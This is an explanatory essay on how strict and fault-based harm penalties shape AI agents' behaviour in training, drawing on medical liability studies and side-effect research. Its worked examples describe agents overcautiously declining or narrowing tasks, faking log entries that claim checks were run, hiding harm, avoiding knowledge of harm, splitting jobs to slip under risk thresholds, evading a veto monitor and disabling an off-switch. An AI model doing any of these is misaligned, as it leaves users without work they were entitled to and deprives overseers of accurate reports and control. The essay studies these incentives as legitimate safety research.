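US medical malpractice law is a negligence rule, yet even careful doctors may order tests or treatments of little value because they fear being sued. This practice, called defensive medicine, is hard to measure because there are few places where some patients can sue and similar patients cannot, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

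In the US military health system, active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their dependents can, and so can anyone the system sends to a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared these groups and used the closure of base hospitals to study patients who had to change where they were treated for reasons unrelated to their health. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the reduction appeared to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study.

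*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) studied elderly Medicare patients with serious heart disease. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability lowered medical spending by 5% to 9%, without substantial effects on deaths or complications. NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* adds that the effect was larger for patients with less severe heart disease, for whom the case for intensive treatment was presumably weaker. The extra treatment that liability encouraged cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

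Fear of lawsuits can also make doctors do less. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* notes that they may avoid high-risk patients or refuse to perform risky procedures. If they do, reducing liability could increase spending. Refusing a patient is like an AI agent not acting, and performing only the safer procedures is like an agent doing only part of a task. Both can happen under a rule that makes people pay only for negligence.

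One likely cause is uncertainty about what a court will require, which Calfee and Craswell showed can lead people to take too much care. The standard can also rise over time. If most doctors order an unnecessary scan to be safe, a court may come to treat the scan as normal care, and a cautious doctor then has to do even more. A trainer who defined reasonable care as whatever most agents do could start the same cycle.

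Another cause is that the patient's insurer, not the doctor, usually pays for the scan, so even a small fear of being sued can be enough reason to order it. Similarly, an agent that loses nothing by interrupting its user could avoid penalties by repeatedly asking for confirmation. A trainer could reduce this by lowering the agent's reward based on how much of the user's time it takes.

These medical studies compare negligence liability with weaker liability or none, so they support the claim that a fault-based penalty can cause overcaution, but not the claim that it causes more overcaution than a strict penalty would.

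### Avoiding knowledge of harm

People sometimes avoid finding out whether they are hurting others. In the 2007 study *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had people choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for another person, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the even split.

In another version, participants didn't know whether taking the $6 would hurt the other person or help them. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not. When taking the $6 did hurt the other person, fewer than half of participants chose the even split. *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 paper by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined studies with a total of 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. The option to stay ignorant reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

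Participants in these games faced no legal penalty, so staying ignorant protected their self-image rather than their money. A rule that penalized only harms an actor knew about would add a financial reason to stay ignorant. A negligence standard can remove that reason by requiring reasonable checks, such as finding out who owns a folder before deleting it.

People may also cause harm together to share the blame. The University of Alabama School of Law summarizes experiments by Shahar Dillbary, Cherie Metcalf and Brock Stoddard, in which people could be as likely to commit a tort under a liability rule as under none. The researchers found that group liability could encourage people to act with as many other wrongdoers as possible. If a trainer divided a strict penalty among several agents, each agent would lose less when more of them took part, which could create a similar incentive.

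### Which human responses might carry over

People respond to more than the amount they pay. In Eisenberg and Engel's *Unpacking Negligence Liability* (2016), a statement of the expected behaviour, an expression of disapproval and an order to pay damages each had a separate effect. According to Jotwell, an online legal journal, subjects reduced a risky activity even when the experimenters only announced the desirable level, without a sanction. In Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach's *Fines versus Damages* (2024), people took less care when they faced a fine that supported a good cause than when they faced damages of the same amount.

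A reward function contains no such distinctions. If two penalties lower an agent's score by the same amount in the same situations, they train it the same way, whatever their purpose. Language models learn from human writing before they receive these penalties, so they may start with some human habits of caution. Further training can strengthen or weaken those habits, depending on how caution affects the score.

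Doctors may also fear for their reputation, and a company may fear bankruptcy. An agent has no assets, and its trainer can make a penalty as large as the scoring rule allows. Even people in the Jena experiment took about as much care when the possible harm exceeded what they could pay as when they could pay for all of it.

Effects that come from the payoffs themselves are more likely to carry over to trained agents. In the disk clean-ups described earlier, the full cost of a job was $2.50 under a strict penalty and $2 under a fault-based one. If a clean-up is worth $2.60, the agent gains 10 cents by accepting it under the strict penalty and 60 cents under the fault-based one. A perfectly trained agent would accept in both cases, but one that still makes mistakes would probably decline more often under the strict penalty, because it would lose only 10 cents by declining.

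## What each rule rewards when it is written into a training objective

To train an agent under either rule, a developer has to write the rule as a training objective, the quantity that training is designed to maximize. The developer can then calculate which behaviour would score highest for a perfect learner. A real agent may learn something else, because it makes a limited number of attempts and luck affects many of them.

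### The two objectives

Let V be the value of the work to the user minus the cost of any precautions, H the expected harm to bystanders, and w the penalty weight. Under a strict penalty, the agent's average score is

V − w × H.

Under a fault-based penalty, its average score is

V − w × H if it took less care than the standard required, and

V if it met the standard.

Researchers have published objectives of the strict form. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) subtracts λ times the harm from a person's utility, where harm is how much worse off the agent's action left the person than some default action would have. The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 80% survive, so an objective that counts only survivors scores the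 treatments equally. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment, 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, so the first treatment scores higher for any positive λ.

That formula has no term for care, but the choice of default can reintroduce it. Richens and colleagues suggest judging negligent medical decisions against standard clinical practice. With that default, a doctor who follows standard practice does no harm by definition, so the strict formula works much like a fault-based one.

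*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a similar objective, which subtracts a weight β times the estimated share of people who do worse than they would under a reference action. In the paper's example, four patients each have two rounds of treatment. Surgery in both rounds gives a total outcome of 30 and causes harm in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate. Compared with medication, the second surgery adds an average of 0.25 per patient but harms half of them, so the objective rejects it once β exceeds 0.5.

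### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to do a large clean-up of a shared server. The agent can decline, do a narrow job that covers only the easily identified folders, or do the full job with or without ownership checks. The checks lower the score by 2. The figures are invented, and bold marks the best score in each column.

| Option | Value (V) | Expected harm (H) | Strict, w = 1 | Strict, w = 3 | Strict, w = 5 | Fault-based, w = 1 | Fault-based, w = 5 |
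|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow job | 4 | 1 | 3 | **1** | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Full job, no checks | 10 | 8 | 2 | −14 | −30 | 2 | −30 |
| Full job with checks | 8 | 3 | **5** | −1 | −7 | **8** | **8** |

When the weight w is 1, the penalty equals the true harm, and the strict agent does the full job with checks. This is the best choice for society, as Shavell's analysis of strict liability would predict. The agent reduces the scope of the job when the weight is above 2, declines the job when it is above 4, and skips the checks when it is below 0.4. The trainer therefore has to set the weight between 0.4 and 2 to get the right behaviour.

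The fault-based agent does the full job with checks at any weight above 0.25. A smaller weight is enough to make it careful because a careless agent is penalized for all 8 units of harm, including the 3 that the checks would not have prevented. The narrow job counts as careful in the table, but this doesn't affect the agent's choice because the narrow job is never worth more than 4.

As with damages set too high, a penalty weight that is far too high does not stop the fault-based agent from doing useful work. But suppose the server is more dangerous, so that the full job has an expected harm of 9 with checks and 14 without, while the narrow job is unchanged. The fault-based agent still does the full job with checks, which leaves society 1 worse off than if the agent had declined. The strict agent, with a penalty weight of 1, does the narrow job, for a net gain of 3.

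Changing the weight does not make the fault-based agent choose the narrow job here. Above a weight of about 0.14 it does the full job with checks, and below that it does the full job without them. The trainer would have to write a limit on the job's size into the standard of care. The full job with checks would then score −1 at a weight of 1, and the agent would choose the narrow job.

Reducing scope is therefore a mistake on the first server but the right choice on the second. An experiment that measured only how much of each job an agent completed could not distinguish the two cases.

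The strict agent switches abruptly partly because it has only four options. If an agent can scale its work up or down gradually, a heavy penalty may reduce that work only slightly. Richens and colleagues used a model fitted to clinical trials to calculate the best dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose only from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the top of the range, slightly more benefit came with much more harm, so a lower dose could avoid 90% of the harm for a 2% loss of effect. An agent might similarly avoid most of the expected harm by leaving out a few doubtful folders.

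### Mistakes, excuses and concealment

So far the trainer has measured care perfectly. If it instead mistakes careful work for careless work 10% of the time, a careful agent receives, on average, a tenth of the penalty for its residual harm. For careful options, the fault-based penalty then works like a strict penalty with a tenth of the weight. On the first server, the agent would switch to the narrow job at a weight of 20 and decline at 40, instead of at 2 and 4. Errors in judging care therefore bring back the strict penalty's overcaution, but only at much higher weights.

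An agent can also try to cause such errors. Suppose it can prepare an excuse for 0.5, such as a log entry suggesting that it ran the checks, and that the excuse works with probability q. At a weight of 1, skipping the checks and using the excuse earns

10 − 0.5 − 8 × (1 − q).

When q is above about 0.81, this exceeds the 8 the agent would earn by doing the checks. At a weight of 3, the excuse has to work about 94% of the time to beat doing the checks. A heavier penalty therefore protects against unreliable excuses, but not against one that always works, which earns 9.5 at any weight. Excuses also reduce the agent's reward less if it needs them only after something has gone wrong. If one careless job in ten does harm, the average reduction falls to 0.05, and skipping the checks earns more once q exceeds about 0.76.

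Under a strict penalty, an excuse about care lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 and brings no benefit. Hiding the harm can increase reward under both rules, but under the strict one it does so at a lower probability of success. Suppose hiding harm also lowers reward by 0.5 and works with probability r. At a weight of 1, a strict agent that has done its checks gains by hiding the remaining harm once r exceeds about 0.17. If r exceeds 0.6, it gets the most reward by skipping the checks as well. Under a fault-based penalty, a careful agent gains nothing by hiding harm, and a careless one gains only if r exceeds 0.81.

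A trainer who relies on the agent's own reports of harm should worry about concealment more than one who measures harm independently, for example by comparing the server with a backup.

### How luck affects learning

The table uses average harm, but in training the harm comes from individual accidents. Suppose the expected harm of 3 from a checked full job comes from a 5% chance of a loss of 60. At a weight of 1, the strict penalty leaves the agent with a reward of 8 on 95% of runs and −52 on the other 5%. The fault-based penalty leaves it with 8 on every run.

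Training procedures that compare each attempt with its group's average often also divide the difference by the spread of the group's scores. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) calculates that if a grader wrongly fails one of eight equally good attempts, that attempt scores −2.47 and each of the others scores 0.35. If one of eight careful clean-ups did harm through bad luck, it would also score −2.47, whether it lost a folder or a hospital database, because dividing by the spread cancels out the size of the harm.

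Sakib also trained a small language model to use tools in a simulated back office. When the grader wrongly failed 10% of successful attempts, scores still differed within 56% of the groups in which every attempt had succeeded. In other runs, the tools failed at random, and luck explained 33% to 38% of the variation in scores at the start of training and 44% to 53% at the end. Under a fault-based penalty, mistakes in judging the agent's care would add similar noise.

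Under a strict penalty, the noise from accidents can favour doing nothing. In a group of seven checked clean-ups and one refusal, at least one clean-up does harm about 30% of the time. The refusal then scores above the group's average, even at a weight of 1, where the full job is clearly worth doing. In the other 70% of groups, the refusal scores below average. If the trainer only subtracts the average from each score, the net effect over many groups is correct, and the agent learns to do the job.

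Dividing by the spread upsets this balance and can make the agent less cautious. At a weight of 3, refusing scores 0 under the strict objective and the full job scores −1, so refusing ranks higher. After the division, though, refusing scores −2.47 when no clean-up goes wrong and only about 0.24 when one does, so on average training would push the agent to do the full job. If the same expected harm came as a loss of 5 in 60% of jobs, training at that weight would favour refusing. Frequent small accidents are therefore more likely than rare large ones to cause inaction, and the agent may give too little weight to rare disasters.

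Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed this distortion more generally. Dividing by the spread multiplies each penalty's weight by that penalty's variation and divides it by the total score's variation, so the effective weight changes from group to group. They tested this in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal and was allowed to step on lava or run its battery low in up to 1% of episodes. Their procedure raised each weight when violations exceeded that limit and lowered it when they fell below. When they combined the reward and penalties before dividing by the spread, violations quickly fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the weights were small. When they scaled each part separately, the agent committed violations about as often as the limit allowed.

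With a limit on harm, the trainer also doesn't have to guess a weight. On the first server, a limit of 3 on expected harm would allow the full job with checks, while a limit of 1 would allow only the narrow job. The trainer still has to know how much harm is acceptable, and any limit below 1 would make the agent decline at least some of the time.

Inaction is a greater danger on tasks the agent cannot yet do. If all eight attempts fail, their scores differ only by the penalty, so an attempt that did nothing scores at least as well as any other. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. A strict penalty scores a careful attempt that fails and does harm below one that did nothing, but a fault-based penalty scores the two equally, so it gives the agent no reason to stop trying carefully.

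Early bad luck can also have a lasting effect, because an agent that avoids a task gathers little evidence that it was wrong to avoid it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) studies this "hot stove effect". In one example, a learner twice tries an option whose average payoff is zero. It tries the option ten more times if the first results were good on average, but only once more if they were bad. Its final estimate averages −0.14 when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and −0.71 when they have a standard deviation of 5. About 58% of learners underrate the option.

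Under a strict penalty, the reward from careful work varies more, so this bias towards inaction should be stronger. The bias fades as the agent gathers evidence. A trainer could speed this up by making the agent keep attempting full jobs for a while after an accident.

### Reducing the effect of luck

A trainer who controls the simulation can give every attempt in a group the same luck. Sakib did this with tool failures, and the trained agents succeeded in 66.8% of final tests, compared with 61.8% with separate luck. But the comparison used only three pairs of training runs, and the improvement over the course of training did not meet the criterion Sakib had set in advance. The agent also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score, and this happened in more than half the groups with shared luck, compared with about 13% with separate luck.

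Shared luck would help with accidental harm mainly when comparing one way of doing the job with another. If the same false ownership record misled all seven agents that attempted a clean-up, they would all receive the same penalty, but an eighth that refused would avoid it and still look better.

Another approach estimates what the agent's own action contributed. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as separating skill from luck. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a test in which an agent chose between a path where its final action decided the reward and one where chance did. The proposed method compared the actual outcome with the one a different action would have produced under the same random noise. It outperformed all the alternatives when noise was heavy, but several of them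 did as well or better when there was none.

The simplest remedy is to penalize expected harm, as the surgery objective does. Each checked full job would then lose 3, whether or not it led to an accident. The average penalty stays the same, but luck no longer affects the score. This requires a good estimate of the risk, and an agent gains nothing from a precaution that the estimate ignores. Penalizing actual harm avoids that problem, so a trainer might use estimates for familiar risks and actual harm for the rest.

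Luck distorts an agent's behavior most when the objective penalizes the agent for things it did not cause. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and can make a trade that adds $10 for certain. If its objective penalizes all variation in the return, the assistant never makes that trade, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. If the objective penalizes only harm relative to leaving the investment alone, the assistant never lowers the expected return.

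### Very large weights and absolute bans

The two rules differ most when the weight is very large, because either penalty then approaches an absolute ban. *Bounded Morality* (2026) gives a formula for such a ban, in which a permitted action keeps its ordinary value and a forbidden one scores minus infinity. The agent must decline both server jobs if the ban covers any chance of harm to a bystander, but it can still do the full job with checks if the ban covers only careless harm.

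An infinite penalty is rarely necessary. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) cites a proof that, in standard reinforcement learning, a large enough finite penalty gives the same solutions as a strict safety constraint. In the server example, any weight above 4 has the same effect as a ban on harm. But *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty weights can make learning noisier and agents overly cautious.

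*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) defends absolute bans on some acts. If an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely that its goals are wrong than that the killing is justified. A ban would stop the system even if its other values were badly mistaken. The argument is strongest for acts that are almost never right, so it is weaker for deleting a folder that might belong to someone else, which is sometimes right.

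Forbidding every risk of killing would forbid even a drive to the supermarket, so Barrington proposes calculating how much an act is expected to violate a duty and rounding the result to the nearest multiple of some number n. The agent first narrows its options to the acts with the smallest rounded violation, then picks the most valuable of them. Harm still counts against an act in the second step, so the agent still takes small risks into account.

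On the first server, the result of this rule depends on n. If n is 1, even the narrow job's expected harm of 1 counts as a violation, so the agent declines. If n is 4, the narrow job's harm rounds to zero but the checked full job's harm of 3 rounds up to 4, so the agent does the narrow job. If n is 10, the checked full job is also permitted, and the agent does it because it is the most valuable permitted option. On the more dangerous server, an n of 10 rules out the full job but still permits the narrow one. A ban with a threshold can therefore avoid paralysis and still prevent the harmful job, but the trainer has to choose n about as carefully as a penalty weight.

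Under a threshold, an agent could also avoid a penalty by splitting up a job. With n at 4, the checked full job is forbidden, but three parts with an expected harm of 1 each would all be permitted. Barrington suggests tightening the threshold as the agent takes more risks. That would prevent the splitting, but an agent that kept working would eventually use up its allowance and have to stop, however careful it was. The trainer would need to decide when to renew the allowance.

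A threshold can also reward ignorance. In another of Barrington's examples, Ronnie points a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at Amber. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If the bullet is anywhere else, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Ronnie doesn't know where the bullet is, and a 1% risk of killing is small enough to round to zero, so under the threshold he should pull the trigger. If he knew where the bullet was, he should not pull the trigger in either case.

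Barrington accepts this result and argues that it is reasonable for someone who believes in absolute duties. But it means Ronnie does better, by his own standards, if he does not look. Similarly, an agent might avoid an ownership check that could turn a small, permitted risk into a certain, forbidden harm, unless the standard of care required the check.

An agent that estimates its own risks could also learn to produce artificially low estimates if these let it finish jobs it would otherwise have to abandon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that thresholds may encourage AI companies to do the same.

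Barrington offers two ways to train an agent that respects such bans. The trainer could punish the agent for taking an unacceptable risk even when nothing goes wrong. An agent that prescribed a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, for example, would be punished even if the patient recovered. Alternatively, one part of the system could propose actions and a separately trained part could veto those that are too risky. The first part would learn to propose only what the second accepts. If the second part missed some kinds of risk, though, the first could learn to propose actions that carry them.

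Bans can also make learning harder. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model on a score that fell to zero after any serious violation, and its score on real scenes dropped from 0.651 to 0.612. When they set a separate limit for each kind of violation, that result rose to 0.774. The all-or-nothing score treated an attempt that broke one rule the same as one that broke several, so the model got little credit for partial improvement.

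Several restrictions together can cause a different kind of paralysis. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot whose safety monitor forbids slightly risky squares, while other controls discourage detours and starting to move. The robot keeps comparing routes but never moves. Each restriction may be reasonable alone, so testing them separately could miss the problem.

Absolute bans work best when the agent can identify actions that are completely safe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) trained a simulated vehicle to keep to its lane and a simulated drone to follow a looping path. Each could take an action only if a backup controller could still return it to a safe state afterward. Both stayed safe in every test and outperformed those trained with the comparison methods. The safety guarantee depends on knowing exactly how the vehicle or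 drone will respond to each command.

An agent working on other people's computers rarely has that knowledge, but a developer can make more of its actions reversible. If the agent moved folders into storage for a month instead of deleting them, their owners could recover most of what it removed by mistake. That would lower the residual harm and leave fewer cases where the two penalties lead to different choices.

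## Deciding which harms the agent caused: side-effect penalties in small simulated worlds

The calculations above assumed that the trainer knew how much harm the agent had caused, which can be difficult to work out even under a strict penalty. If another firm's folder is missing after a clean-up, the agent may have deleted it, or the firm may have. Even if the agent did, a faulty script may have been about to delete the same folder.

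Courts usually start with the "but for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) states a nearly identical definition in a formal language for describing actions, which could help programmers build that definition into robots. The test requires a baseline, meaning a course of events to compare with what actually happened.

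Much of the work on baselines comes from research on impact regularization, which penalizes an agent's unintended effects on its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

r − β × d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the two differ, and β is the penalty weight. With a suitable β, an agent would still break eggs to make an omelette, because there is no other way to make one, but it would walk around a vase, because the detour barely reduces its task reward.

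### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Every later change then counts against the agent, including changes other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. Eating the dish can't be undone, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer. On a shared server, an agent with this baseline could lower its penalty by stopping another firm from deleting its own old files.

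A second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, which applies the "but for" test to everything the agent has done. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline may give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another simulated world, a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent can be penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

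A penalty that counted only losses to bystanders would remove this incentive, because nobody loses when the agent saves a vase. But the agent could still break the vase later without penalty, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

The third baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the current step. Each action then affects the penalty once, when the agent takes it. After rescuing the vase, the agent is not penalized for leaving it alone, but it is penalized for putting the vase back on the belt.

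This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The trainer therefore has to run simulations, called rollouts, of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model of each world, so they could calculate the rollouts exactly. A trainer whose agent works on real servers would have to estimate them.

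Doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. Since the baseline is a crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Rollouts would add the opposite error, because the agent would be penalized on entering the road for a crash that its steering was going to prevent. Similarly, an agent moving a database could be penalized at the start for the damage that stopping halfway would cause. That would discourage it from starting any job that is dangerous to abandon. A better baseline for the car would be to follow the road, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

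### Measuring how much the agent changed

One way to penalize side effects is to measure how hard it would be to get from the current state back to the baseline. This penalty reaches its maximum once the agent does something irreversible, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

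d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already in x and 0 if the agent can never reach x. In one version, it is also lower when the agent needs more steps to reach x.

Suppose a world has 100 states, which differ in where the agent stands and whether each of two vases is broken. Breaking one vase makes the 50 states in which that vase is whole unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 if the number of steps needed to reach a state doesn't matter. Breaking both makes 75 states unreachable and raises the penalty to 0.75.

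The clean-up agent would receive a large penalty for deleting the only copy of a folder and little or none for moving it to storage. But relative reachability weights every state equally, so the agent could be penalized as much for losing a temporary file as for losing a year's work. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of extra goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue those goals. Let Qᵢ(a) be the total reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

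Penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|.

The trainer adds up how much an action changes the reward the agent could collect for each extra goal, counting gains and losses alike. It divides this total by the sum of the Qᵢ(∅), the rewards the agent could collect if it did nothing, then multiplies by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward. Suppose the agent could collect 10 and 6 for two extra goals if it did nothing, or 7 and 8 if it deleted a folder. The changes of 3 and 2 add up to 5, and dividing by 16 gives about 0.31. At a weight of 0.67, deleting the folder reduces the agent's reward by about 0.21.

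The extra goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that spilled paint gets in the way of many goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will probably avoid spilling it. Five random goals were enough in one of their test worlds.

The method penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But this also means the method penalizes change in general, whether or not anyone is worse off, so an agent could lose reward for repairing a stranger's folder.

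### What the gridworld tests found

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In each, the agent could cause one side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it
- bumping into a person who is walking back and forth
- disabling its own off-switch
- rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt
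- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

The table shows which tests each version failed.

| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Attainable utility preservation, compared with doing nothing at each step | None |
| The same, learned by trial and error without rollouts | Off-switch |
| Starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Never-acted baseline | Vase |
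| Penalty for losses of ability only | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability, with a never-acted baseline | Off-switch, vase |

The agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests, so the wrong baselines created those failures. Krakovna and colleagues found the same when they scored behaviour from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (ideal). Without a penalty, their agent scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant and 0.98 in the vase world. Relative reachability lowered the sushi score to 0 with the starting-state baseline, and most versions of it lowered the vase score to 0 with the never-acted baseline. A penalty that misjudges what the agent caused can therefore lead to worse behaviour than no penalty.

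Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and reported the best result, so their scores show what each method can achieve with a well-chosen weight. Turner and colleagues also reported results for poorly chosen weights. Their agent began pushing the crate into the corner when the weight λ was small, and never reached its goal when λ was above 1.

The agent stopped at that point because of how the method measures impact. Reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer collect reward for any of its extra goals. The method therefore counted finishing as losing every ability the agent had, and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When the weight λ was above 1, the agent lost reward by completing the job even if it had damaged nothing. In the server example, by contrast, a heavy strict penalty caused inaction because even careful work did some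 harm.

For the version without rollouts, no weight λ worked in every world. It left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those weights it did not reach the goal in the other worlds either. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy weight and lowering it until the agent does its job, which makes a trainer less likely to release an agent that is too reckless.

In all five worlds, an agent could avoid the side effect. In the off-switch world it had to leave its task unfinished, but in the other four it could finish the task or leave others' work alone with little loss. A careful agent therefore left no residual harm, so strict and fault-based penalties would have given it the same score. The tests are useful for comparing baselines, but they can't show whether penalizing residual harm causes inaction.

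Tong, Lu and colleagues built gridworlds in which the agent sometimes had to cause damage to help someone (*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, 2025). The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 for each step. Some squares held large water vats, and in some layouts a person was trapped in a vat and could get out only if the agent smashed it.

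In one layout, the vat stood on the shortest route to the goal. An agent with no side-effect penalty smashed it to get through and freed the person in 98.7% of runs. Tong and colleagues then added a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation, with doing nothing at each step as the baseline, and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. When they also rewarded the agent for improving the other person's situation, the rate rose to 99.8%.

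The penalty applied to breaking the vat but not to leaving the person inside, because the person would also have stayed there if the agent had done nothing. Making the penalty depend on fault would not by itself change this, since leaving the person inside would still not count as a harm. The trainer would need either to reward helping separately or to use a baseline in which the agent rescues the person.

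### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues measure how well off a person is instead of how many options the agent has. The harm, compared with a default action, is

h = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))],

where U is the person's utility, or how well off they are. E is an average over what the default action might have led to, given what actually happened. Gains count as zero, so a benefit to one person doesn't cancel a loss to another.

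In the earlier medical example, the riskier treatment saves 40% of all patients, who would otherwise have died, and kills 10% who would have lived. An objective based on survival counts only the net gain of 30 percentage points. Separating harm from benefit lets the trainer give extra weight to the deaths the treatment causes. The person harmed in this example is the agent's patient, but a trainer could use a bystander's utility in the same formula.

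Richens and colleagues also proved a theorem about objectives that score only actions and their outcomes. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the agent choose a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would have been less harmful and at least as good for the person. Retraining the agent in the changed world does not prevent this. The theorem applies when there are at least two alternatives to the default and the person cares about the outcome as well as the action.

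Suppose a trainer adds a penalty for deaths after the riskier treatment. Later, a manufacturing problem makes the safer treatment deadly to some patients, while an improved formula makes the other one safe. If both still save 80% of patients, the added penalty makes the agent favor the treatment that now kills people. Retraining doesn't fix this because the error is in the objective. A penalty on counterfactual harm avoids the problem if the trainer has an accurate model of cause and effect in the changed world.

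The theorem proves that a damaging change exists for every such objective, but not that one is likely. It still gives a reason not to penalize an agent for every file missing at the end of a job. Such a penalty might work on a server nobody else is using, but if other people start deleting files during the job, the agent has the same reason to interfere as the agent in the sushi restaurant.

The aripiprazole study mentioned earlier shows how this can happen with a plausible objective. Richens and colleagues measured harm relative to taking no drug. Near the best dose, giving up 0.2% of the benefit would halve the harm.

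They also considered an objective that penalizes variation in patients' outcomes. In the original model, results vary more at higher doses, so this objective also favours lower, less harmful doses. They then changed the model so that untreated patients' symptoms varied widely and the drug made them vary less. The dose that scored best on the same objective was now less effective and more harmful than the one that maximized the benefit.

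### How the default action makes the rule stricter or more lenient

Richens and colleagues leave the default action to whoever is measuring the harm. Their examples show how much depends on it:

| What happened | Default action | Did it do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient received the safer treatment and died | No treatment | No |
| A doctor who should have given the safer treatment gave nothing, and the patient died | The safer treatment | Yes |
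| A passer-by with no duty to the patient gave nothing, and the patient died | No treatment | No |
| A doctor followed the guidelines and gave the riskier treatment, and the patient died of an allergic reaction | No treatment | Yes |

If the default in the last case were to follow the guidelines, the doctor would have done no harm. Richens and colleagues prefer no treatment as the default here because they want to know whether the treatment itself was harmful. A trainer who uses inaction as the default penalizes careful agents for bad luck, as a strict penalty does, but can avoid this by using careful conduct as the default instead.

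Courts make a similar choice in negligence cases, where they compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. In the case of the barge Anna C, for example, the court considered what would have happened with an attendant aboard.

Using careful conduct as the default differs slightly from using a fault-based penalty. In the first server example, the full job did 8 units of harm without ownership checks and 3 with them. If those 3 units would have been lost either way, an agent is penalized for only 5 units when it skips the checks, so it does them at any penalty weight above 0.4. Under the fault-based penalty, which counts all 8 units, any weight above 0.25 is enough. As with the fault-based penalty, no weight is too high. This is the reduced penalty that Calfee and Craswell considered for courts, and it has the same weakness if the agent may escape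 the penalty.

The default can also be a human making the decisions. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares experts' accuracy when using a decision aid with their accuracy alone, and limits how much harm the aid may do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent against one that hands every decision to a human. A trainer who measured harm this way would penalize the agent only for damage the human would have avoided, so the rule would be very lenient if the human were careless.

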